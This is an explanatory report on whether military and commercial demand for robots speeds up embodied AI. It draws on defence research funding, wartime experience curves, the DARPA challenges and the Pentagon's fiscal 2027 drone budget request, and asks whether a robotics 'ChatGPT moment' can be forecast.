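# Military and commercial demand for robots, and whether a threshold in robotics can be forecast

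## What embodied AI is and what would count as a threshold

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical machine in response to data from its sensors. Examples include a delivery drone that steers around a tree and a robot arm that tightens its grip when a parcel slips. Armed forces and companies are spending heavily on such machines. Many people who build or fund them expect this spending to push robotics past a threshold, and some name the year. A threshold here is a stated level of capability, reliability, cost or output that would change how people use robots once it was reached. It is uncertain how much demand speeds up the technology and whether anyone can predict when a threshold will be crossed. Both questions depend on which machines and which threshold are meant.

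Researchers have not agreed on a definition of embodied AI. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a congress of automotive engineers, describes it as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device in the real world. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also counts simulated agents as embodied, and uses "physical AI" for a class that includes systems not contained in one body, such as a traffic-control system that uses road detectors to retime signals. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) excludes simulated agents and pre-programmed machines. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call the term partly a marketing technique to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

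### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous machines

A scripted robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed, like the factory arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, defines autonomous robots as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control. The review notes that this definition excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use.

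One robot can switch between these modes. Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices but needed teleoperation in many unusual situations. Engineers also use teleoperation to make training data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns from the recordings. A video of a robot at work may therefore show the skill of a person controlling it, and viewers often cannot tell.

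Sales figures also mix the modes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the standard annual counts, defines an industrial robot as any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes that works in industrial automation. The definition doesn't require learning or adapting, so the scripted welder qualifies. For service robots, which work outside industrial automation, IFR includes some manually controlled devices with little or no autonomy. Yet under the definitions in its 2021 service-robot report, a guided vehicle that follows a marked path is only a "robotic device", because it cannot choose its own route. Company totals mix the modes as well. Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units, most of which have limited autonomy, according to Rivière and Denain. A rise in any of these totals is therefore only weak evidence that buyers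 want embodied AI, though it is good evidence that they want machines.

Military terms do not correspond neatly to embodied AI. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition concerns only targets, so it excludes a vehicle that drives itself across a minefield but waits for a soldier's order to fire. Just Security adds that officials and academics often use the competing terms for human control interchangeably. "Uncrewed" is an even looser term. An uncrewed ground vehicle is a land vehicle with nobody aboard, whether teleoperated or autonomous, so a budget line for such vehicles may fund no AI.

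The machines come in a few main forms. Arms are bolted to the floor or mounted on a mobile base. Wheeled robots suit flat surfaces, quadrupeds (four-legged "robot dogs") suit rough ground, and drones fly. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people and can in principle use stairs, doors and tools made for people, although Rivière and Denain find that they are rarely the best choice in industry. Armies also use uncrewed ground vehicles with wheels or tracks.

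Robots in these forms draw on two skills, navigation and manipulation. Navigation is moving on the ground, in the air or under water without collisions. Manipulation is handling objects, which includes grasping, inserting, folding and assembling them. Rivière and Denain explain that manipulation is harder because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The difference matters for any argument about demand, because an army that orders ten thousand drones is paying mostly for navigation.

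### The demand argument

The argument that demand brings a threshold nearer starts with buyers who want robots. Robot makers get money from their orders and from investors who expect more orders. The firms spend it on research, training data and factories, which improves the robots or makes them cheaper and more numerous, until they cross a threshold. Crossing it would attract more buyers, and the cycle would repeat. Perlo and colleagues suggest a version in which funding improves the models that robots use to predict their surroundings, and development then speeds itself up.

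Some of the money does reach data collection. ACE Robotics, a Chinese startup, raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026. In Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), its chairman, Wang Xiaogang, said that the whole industry had gathered roughly 100,000 hours of data, and that his company expected to record tens of millions of hours within two years by putting light sensors on production-line workers. Firms want this much data because they are building robot foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robot tasks. Researchers try to estimate how much the extra data improves performance by fitting a scaling law, a formula that links performance to the amount of data, model size or computation.

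Every step can fail, though. A product people like may earn its maker too little to spread. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. Six years after he saw them working well on a university campus, the company was far bigger but its robots were not everywhere, which he suspects is because of thin margins and maintenance costs. Investment can also arrive before the customers who would put robots to work. Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances* reports that shares in the Chinese robot maker Unitree rose nearly sixfold on their first day in August 2026, while its prospectus showed that most of its customers were universities and research institutions. Finally, the money may not fund autonomy. Orders for teleoperated vehicles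 pay for motors, batteries and radios that an autonomous successor could reuse, but not necessarily for perception and decision-making software.

Capability also drives demand. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, describes the threshold as the tipping point that would start "explosive growth" in the industry. Rivière and Denain argue that a home robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market even at a price of around $20,000. So if sales and capability rise together, the correlation alone doesn't show which caused the other. A demand shock (a sudden, large rise in the quantity buyers want) is more informative when its cause lies outside the technology, as it does in a war.

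### Four kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a named task at a named success rate, often with a minimum speed. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. Rivière and Denain write their tests in this form, so anyone can check whether a machine has passed. For warehouse picking, a robot must move items of widely varying weight and fragility with a success rate over 99%. For cable work, it must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case, and the computer must then boot.

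A robot that passes a test in one room with one set of objects has achieved much less than one that can pass it anywhere. Transfer means performing a learned skill with objects, in places or on robots that were not part of training, and a transfer threshold has to specify how unfamiliar the setting must be. In the Epoch AI review, a robot that inserts keys must handle new keys and locks, and a robot that assembles furniture must not have trained on the model it builds. The review considers transfer the main bottleneck and warns against assuming it from a demonstration.

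A robot crosses the cost threshold when it does a job for less than the wage for the same work. Its cost includes repairs, energy and the time of the people who rescue it, as well as the purchase price, and the cost of each job also depends on the robot's speed. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and argue that a 20-hour working day compensates. It does so only partly, since a robot working at a quarter of human speed does in 20 hours what a person does in 5, which is less than one shift. Such a robot can still cross the threshold if it is cheap enough. Lee worries about repairs, because a machine that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will not pay for itself at any plausible price.

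Output, in units a year, is the easiest of the four to count, but it can rise without the others. The research firm IDC estimated that makers shipped more than 18,000 humanoids in 2025, but performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for over 85% of deployments, as Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* reported. Conversely, one excellent prototype changes little, and Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid with all the characteristics of a person and 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

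### The "ChatGPT moment"

Robotics executives seldom name a threshold in any of these forms. They speak of "the ChatGPT moment for robotics", after the chatbot whose release in late 2022 set off the present AI boom. In a January 2026 press release from the chipmaker Nvidia (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the moment "is here". In his keynote that week he called it "nearly here", and Fortune (2026) noted that a year earlier he had said it was "around the corner". Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Huang explaining that this is when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world. He gave no task, success rate, price or number of machines, so it is hard to see what observation could have proved him wrong.

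Others take the phrase to be about adoption. O'Connor, in *When robots meet commercial reality*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and thinks a threshold in this sense is much further off for robots. That seems right, if only because somebody has to manufacture each robot. Perlo and colleagues use the phrase to cover sharp jumps in capability, deployment and public awareness, which need not happen in the same year.

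Unitree's Wang Xingxing has come closest to proposing a test, but he has changed it. In August 2025, he described a humanoid that could smoothly hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place, according to Liu and Qiao's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025). By April 2026, he wanted robots to complete 80% of tasks through voice commands in 80% of unfamiliar environments, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that he repeated those figures later in the year. His predicted dates have also changed, but the dates for the two tests are forecasts of different events.

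The later version combines capability with transfer, but it doesn't list the tasks, and the result would depend on which ones were included. It is also unclear whether the first 80% refers to attempts or to kinds of task. If a robot succeeds in four out of five attempts at each task, it will complete a chore made up of five such tasks only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A robot that always managed four kinds of task and never managed a fifth would get the same score but be far more useful. The later version also leaves out cost and output. Wang Xiaogang of ACE treats commercial use as a separate event, expecting the "moment" by the end of 2027 and broad commercial use another four to five years after it. A roboticist quoted in ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* guessed that solving the general robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact.

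### When a threshold can be dated

A forecastable threshold has a measurable quantity, a known level to reach and a trend steady enough to give a date with a stated error. Suppose the quantity grows exponentially. Its doubling time, D, is the time it takes to double, so after t months it stands at its current level × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to the target and solving for t gives the crossing time:

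T = D × log₂(target / current)

In a hypothetical case, a robot averages 100 attempts between failures and a buyer needs 10,000. That is a 100-fold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), which would take about 27 months if the average doubles every 4 months and about 11 years if it doubles every 20 months.

The date depends mostly on D, the doubling time. If the buyer needs twice as many attempts between failures, the slower forecast slips by one doubling, or 20 months. If D is 25 months instead of 20, that forecast slips by 33 months. The formula also assumes that D stays constant. If D lengthens from 4 months to 8 at the halfway point, the faster forecast goes from 27 months to 40.

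Lee's account of Waymo, the self-driving car company, is a real counterpart to the invented case. He recalls that ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That increase is less than one percentage point, but it required failures to become a hundred times rarer, and the time this would take proved very hard to predict.

Many robot measurements do not fit the formula. Trials on real machines are expensive, so some researchers compare robot models in tournaments and compute ratings like those of chess players, as It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends. These ratings rank the models, but a buyer cannot learn from them alone how far the best one is from doing a job. A precise test without a trend does not help forecast when a threshold will be reached either. The challenge designer who spoke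 to Scientific American had specified his tasks, and robots met the challenge within months. He admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. For AI that works on computers, evaluators have developed a quantity that can double, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

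Cost is easier to forecast. Lee, sceptical about most dates in robotics, accepts that costs become very predictable once mass production has begun. This is because unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern called the experience curve. If each doubling cut cost by 20%, a robot four times too expensive would need a little over six doublings to reach an acceptable cost. The date then depends on how fast buyers place orders, so forecasting it requires a forecast of demand.

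For the other thresholds, the effect of demand depends on whether it changes the level of performance or its growth rate. In the invented case, performance doubles every 20 months and reaches the threshold after 133 months. A burst of spending that immediately doubled performance without changing the growth rate would save 20 months. Spending that permanently cut the doubling time to 10 months would save 66.

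## Whether demand has sped up technology in the past

Robotics has had few large and steady buyers, so most of the statistical evidence on demand comes from defence research, wartime factories and industries that were short of workers. Economists who study these cases use "demand" in different senses. It can mean a research grant, which pays for work that may lead to a product, or an order, which pays for the product itself. It can also mean a shortage of workers, which gives employers a reason to place orders.

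### Research money from defence budgets

When a government pays a company to do research, the company may cut its own research budget by the same amount, so no extra research gets done. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested whether this happens by comparing companies' spending on research and development (R&D) with earlier government spending on R&D in the same industry or firm. The data covered industries across OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and individual firms in France.

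"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10% more government-financed R&D led to 5% to 6% more private R&D. Simply comparing industries would mislead if governments favoured those already doing well, so the paper used changes in defence R&D, which depend more on wars and foreign policy than on an industry's commercial prospects.

The effect in dollars depends on how much companies and the government were already spending on research. Suppose companies in an industry spend $1 billion a year on R&D and the government spends $200 million. Then a 10% increase in government money costs $20 million and brings in $50 million to $60 million of private money. If the government spends the $1 billion and companies the $200 million, the same 10% increase costs $100 million and brings in only $10 million to $12 million.

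The paper also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that private R&D rose in the same industry in other countries. If the same is true in robotics, American defence research may help Chinese and Korean firms too, and comparing countries with large and small defence budgets would understate the effect of defence research.

Research budgets and arms purchases can rise together. Companies may then do more research because they expect orders, and the estimated effect of research funding would wrongly include the effect of those orders. This wouldn't weaken the case that military demand matters, but it would make it harder to tell which kind of spending sped up the technology.

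### Open and narrowly specified contracts

The wording of a buyer's request also matters. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied a US Air Force programme that gives research contracts to small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The initial awards were small, at about $50,000 for three months' work in an open competition and $150,000 for nine months' work in a conventional one.

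Evaluators scored the proposals, and the Air Force funded the highest scorers until the money ran out. Firms just above the cutoff were therefore much like firms just below it, apart from the award. Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity to compare winners with losers, giving more weight to firms near the cutoff. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award of this kind.

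Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they seemed to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme. The contract figure has a wide margin of error, so there is stronger evidence that the two kinds of award differ in their effect than for how large the difference is.

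Open competitions drew younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. To check whether this explained the gap, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before they entered an open one. Among these, an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points after controls for the firm's age, size and technology. Within the conventional programme, winners of the more loosely worded competitions also went on to patent more than winners of the tightly worded ones.

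The authors think open awards work partly because they are evidence of demand. A start-up can use an award to show investors that a very large customer is interested in a product the start-up was already developing for private buyers. On this account, a small award can have a large effect if it suggests that bigger orders will follow.

Their measure of military adoption is loose, however, because it counts later contracts even if they are for a different technology. Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later. The award's three-month research project could hardly have produced that contract, though the award may have helped the firm get noticed. Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million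 in contracts by the end of 2023. It already had venture capital, so its success alone doesn't show how much the award contributed.

The result is a reason to doubt that all military spending speeds up robotics equally. An army that asks for a particular vehicle with a particular gripper may get that and little else. But the result comes from small research awards and may not apply to orders for thousands of machines.

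### The experience curve

Large orders can lower costs even if they lead to no new inventions. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of making an aeroplane fell as a factory made more of them. The experience curve expresses this pattern as a formula:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on how to divide investment between technologies, defines the learning rate as the proportion by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. This rate equals 1 − 2^(−b).

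If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. Suppose a company has made 1,000 robots and the latest one cost $100,000. The 2,000th will cost $80,000, the 4,000th $64,000 and the 8,000th $51,200. The cost falls to $50,000 at about the 8,600th robot, but doesn't halve again to $25,000 until about the 74,000th.

The formula describes a correlation, which does not prove that buying lowers costs. Lower prices attract customers, so the fall in cost may be causing the sales. Costs also fall for reasons outside the factory, for example because another industry has made batteries cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how these two effects can together produce what looks like an experience curve.

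Suppose a robot manufacturer learns nothing from production, but cheaper parts cut its costs by 5% a year. Customers buy 2% more for every 1% fall in price, which adds about 10% a year to sales, and sales would have grown by another 10% anyway. Output then grows by about 20% a year and doubles roughly every three and a half years, during which the cost falls by about 16%. A plot of cost against cumulative output would show a neat experience curve with a learning rate of 16%, even though the purchases had not lowered the cost.

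More data from the same market may not show whether costs fell because factories made more or because time passed. When output grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

### Wartime production as a test

American factories in the Second World War offer a way around this problem because the armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of cost. By March 1942, the War Production Board no longer included price among its criteria for placing contracts. Orders also fell as well as rose during the war. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Accumulated experience explains this better than the current rate of production does.

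Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records. One gives monthly labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles. Another gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the last consists of price indices for branches of the War Department. The authors then let cost fall with time as well as with experience:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b) × e^(−gt)

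In this version, t is time in months and g is the monthly rate at which the cost would fall if experience stayed constant. The estimates of b in their main analysis give the learning rates below.

| Wartime records | Learning rate | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven series | 7% | 54% |

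*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, published in the Journal of Economic History in 2022, concludes, as an earlier version did, that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. The evidence is strongest for labour hours. Allowing each branch of the War Department its own time trend made the effect of experience on contract prices disappear, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate.

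The time trend captures progress that did not depend on how many units of a given product the factories had made. Some of that progress may also have come from the war, through new machine tools or military research, so the trend does not show what would have happened in peacetime. Lafond and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because they had no R&D figures for each product. They also cite studies of single products that further complicate the explanation. Thompson found that investment in equipment explained much of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships, which others had attributed to practice. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed, unlike at Ford.

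Price trends also varied widely by product. The prices the Army paid for common goods such as clothing rose during the war, probably in part because factories had already made such goods in huge numbers. Robot makers have much less production experience, so their cumulative output will double sooner.

How many robots would have to be ordered to make them cheap depends heavily on the learning rate. Without allowing for a time trend, Lafond and colleagues found that labour hours fell by 20% each time cumulative output doubled, the same rate that Wright had observed. Their preferred estimate is 14%. To cut a robot's cost to a quarter through experience alone, cumulative output would have to grow about 74-fold at a learning rate of 20%, but nearly 600-fold at 14%.

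Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing settled the main design of the B-17 after building 134 of the nearly 7,000 it made, and later changes were small. Robot makers still redesign their machines often, which may make some of what their workers have learned useless. The wartime records also measure only cost. They support the claim that orders bring a cost threshold nearer, but a factory can get much better at making a robot without the robot getting better at its tasks.

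### Scarce workers and robot adoption

Commercial demand for robots depends partly on how hard it is to find people to do the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that ageing populations create a shortage of middle-aged workers, who specialise in manual production tasks. They found that countries that were ageing faster adopted more robots and other automation technology. Within the United States, they found more robotics-related activity in commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) that were ageing faster. MIT News reported that ageing alone accounted for 35% of the variation in robot adoption among countries.

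Robots cannot have caused the ageing, since the number of 50-year-olds in a country depends mostly on births half a century earlier. Another factor might still explain both ageing and robot use. Japan, Germany and South Korea have ageing populations, but they also have large car industries, which use many robots. Acemoglu told MIT News that the link comes specifically from the industries that ageing affects most and that have work they can automate. A general difference between countries would not easily produce that pattern.

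The 35% describes differences in robot adoption between countries, not the share of all robots that exist because of ageing. It would be the same if ageing countries had only bought robots that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found more innovation in automation in countries that were ageing faster, which is better evidence that labour scarcity speeds up development. But they studied industrial automation, where most robots repeat scripted motions, and employers who were short of welders could use such robots without embodied AI.

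### The DARPA driving races

Governments have also tried to speed up robotics directly. The best-known attempts came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In March 2004, it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along a 150-mile desert route, with nobody aboard or steering remotely. No vehicle finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles before it got stuck at a hairpin bend.

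DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the Grand Challenge in October 2005 on a 132-mile desert course. This time five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. Of the 23 vehicles that started, 22 went farther than the best vehicle had gone the year before.

The best distance had grown 18-fold in 19 months, but this was a poor basis for a forecast. It meant a doubling every four and a half months, and at that rate a car would have driven a million miles without help by the second half of 2010. The trend rested on only two distances. A single bad bend largely determined the first, and the length of the course determined the second. Neither distance measured how often the vehicles failed, and the course was an empty desert track with no pedestrians.

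In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, driverless vehicles had to obey traffic rules on the streets of a disused air base, among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 finished the roughly 60-mile course. Carnegie Mellon came first and Stanford second.

Google then hired from both teams. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined him and eventually ran the project, which became Waymo in 2016. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. Two of his former teammates co-founded the self-driving companies Argo AI and Nuro.

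Waymo started charging for rides near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, but most of those cars had a safety driver. It opened a driverless service there to the general public in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge and more than 16 years after the first race. Private investors paid for most of the work in between. DARPA awarded $5.5 million in prizes for the two later races, whereas Waymo raised more than $2 billion from outside investors in 2020 alone.

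Like the Air Force in its open competitions, DARPA named a result and let the teams choose how to reach it, and investors learned from its prizes which people were worth backing. DARPA did not buy a fleet, so its races are better evidence for the effect of a well-chosen goal than for the effect of large orders.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA announced a contest for disaster robots in 2012, a year after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where radiation had kept people away from equipment they needed to reach. The contest required manipulation as well as navigation. In the finals of June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs. Operators supervised the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable, so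 the contest partly tested teleoperation.

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs, so it avoided much of the walking. Many of the other robots fell over, and the public mainly remembers the event for videos of those falls.

Later robotics work drew on the contest's hardware, software and people. Several teams had used Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics built with DARPA money. The company kept developing the robot under a series of owners and replaced it with an electric version in 2024. DARPA also paid for improvements to Gazebo, a free simulator that robotics researchers still use. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, became head of Toyota's new research institute. Jerry Pratt, a leader of the second-placed team, later became chief technology officer of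 the humanoid maker Figure.

The contest helped keep research on humanoids going, but disaster services, the intended market, have not become major customers. Most humanoids in 2025 still went to uses such as performances and education. Much of the recent progress has come from training control software in simulation and from cheaper electric motors, and few of the teams in 2015 relied on either.

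### A third of ground combat vehicles by 2015

Before any of these contests, Congress had set the much larger goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The goal, set in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, required only remote control, so teleoperated vehicles would have counted. DARPA presented its first race as a way to help meet it.

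The armed forces missed the goal almost completely. The Army's main effort was Future Combat Systems, a plan for crewed and uncrewed vehicles joined by a new communications network. The Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2009, after spending well over $10 billion, and the Army had given up the larger uncrewed vehicles by 2011. In 2015, practically every ground combat vehicle in service still had a crew.

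Most of the expected orders disappeared when Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the programme, so the outcome does not by itself show that the technology failed to respond to demand. Gates objected mainly to the programme's crewed vehicles, whose design he thought took too little account of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress had set a target in law, but robot makers could not count on the Army to buy the vehicles needed to meet it.

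Those same bombs created urgent demand for another machine. US forces bought thousands of small tracked robots, such as iRobot's PackBot, to inspect and disable explosives from a safe distance. This sudden demand came from outside robotics, and manufacturers met it quickly. But soldiers steered the robots by remote control, and in 2015 they still normally did. Remote control already kept soldiers at a distance from the bombs, so buyers had little reason to wait or pay for autonomy.

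### What case histories can establish

Nobody can know how self-driving cars would have developed after 2004 without the Grand Challenge. Research on them was already under way. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Better sensors and faster computers might have led Google or someone else to start a self-driving car project a few years later anyway. If so, the races sped up development by only those few years. The starting point of the military's influence is also hard to define, because the US military had funded Carnegie Mellon's earlier work on driverless vehicles.

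David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the early races and then built a spinning laser sensor that could map a car's surroundings in every direction. Five of the six finishers in the 2007 race used it, and so did Google's first self-driving cars. The use of Hall's sensor and the hiring of Thrun and Urmson are good evidence that the races affected how the industry developed, but they don't show how much later a comparable sensor would have arrived without the races.

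Selection bias is another problem. Writers on technology often cite the Grand Challenge because an industry grew out of it, and they have less reason to mention programmes that led nowhere. A fair estimate of how often such efforts work would require a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew the results, including the goal for 2015 as well as the races.

A single clear failure can still refute a strong claim, and the bomb-disposal robots show that buying thousands of machines does not by itself make them autonomous. To estimate how many months or years a programme saves, researchers need a comparison like the one at the Air Force's cutoff, where similar firms received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Armed forces could make such comparisons possible for robotics now by keeping the scores of firms that narrowly lose contracts. Such scores are easily lost,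 and in 2016 somebody inadvertently destroyed several years of the Air Force's.

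## What armed forces are buying now

In April 2026, the US Defense Department asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests and develops drones and other uncrewed machines. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) called the requested increase apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office. By December, Congress had not approved the request, and officials had said the money was for technology that already exists.

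### The request for fiscal 2027

DAWG took over from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Replicator was struggling by 2025, after criticism from Congress and without steady funding or a permanent place in the Pentagon.

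Reports put the DAWG request at either $53.6 billion or $54.6 billion. The larger figure includes $1 billion in the regular defence budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The department wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's second name for the Defense Department, gives a total of about $74 billion. This adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems to the $53.6 billion.

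The growth in drone spending is much smaller than the more than 240-fold rise in DAWG's budget from $226 million would suggest. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", including operations, training and maintenance, and that the office would have up to five years to spend it. Spread evenly, that would be about $10.7 billion a year. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defence against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new total of about $74 billion is four and a half times the sum of those two requests.

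### What Congress had done by December 2026

The department can't spend the money it requests until Congress approves it. Each year, the armed services committees write a bill that authorises programmes, and the appropriations committees write another that provides the money. The department then obligates the money, mostly by signing contracts, and pays it out as companies deliver, so a robot maker can count on revenue only once it has a contract.

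House appropriators proposed $1 billion for DAWG, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. Senate Republican appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the office as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if DAWG received that $3 billion on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, it would get only about 7% of what the department wanted.

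Neither bill had become law by early December. The government was running on a stopgap measure that was due to expire on 11 December. Such measures normally continue the previous year's rate of spending. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the $350 billion reconciliation bill, which contained almost all the DAWG money, was on course to fail before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Republicans had also worked on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) predicted that the money would go mainly to the costs of the war with Iran, particularly munitions.

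In October, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for roughly $50 billion for mass drone production. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. The two sums probably overlap, because the Congressional Research Service found that nearly all the money for the "Drone Dominance" initiative was already in the reconciliation request.

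Money that Congress approves can be slow to reach companies. Lawmakers gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion through reconciliation in July 2025, and almost a year later it had obligated only half. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites this delay and argues that one-time sums undercut the stable signals that persuade companies to invest in research and factories. If the small Air Force awards described earlier helped firms by making later orders seem likely, a $53.6 billion request that fails in Congress may hurt them by making those orders seem less likely.

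Demand would outlast the reconciliation bill. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon set up a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, which could give this work the permanent organization that Replicator lacked.

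By late November, the Army had supplied soldiers with nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that troops release from aircraft or vehicles, according to Defense Daily. Vector, a start-up, had won an award to build 5,000 drones after finishing fourth in one category of a Pentagon competition. These quantities are far below the "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that Hegseth spoke of for this year.

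### How much would pay for new autonomy

Oliverio gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion.

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics (supplying troops under attack) | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

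Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the money for drones and counter-drone weapons was "all going into existing systems and technologies", but the department had requested the DAWG funds as research money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with him, said research money suited an office that developed new capabilities within weeks and would not keep buying one fixed design. He added that the Pentagon can also buy equipment with research money, though usually not in large lots. The research label is therefore a poor guide to how much research the office would do.

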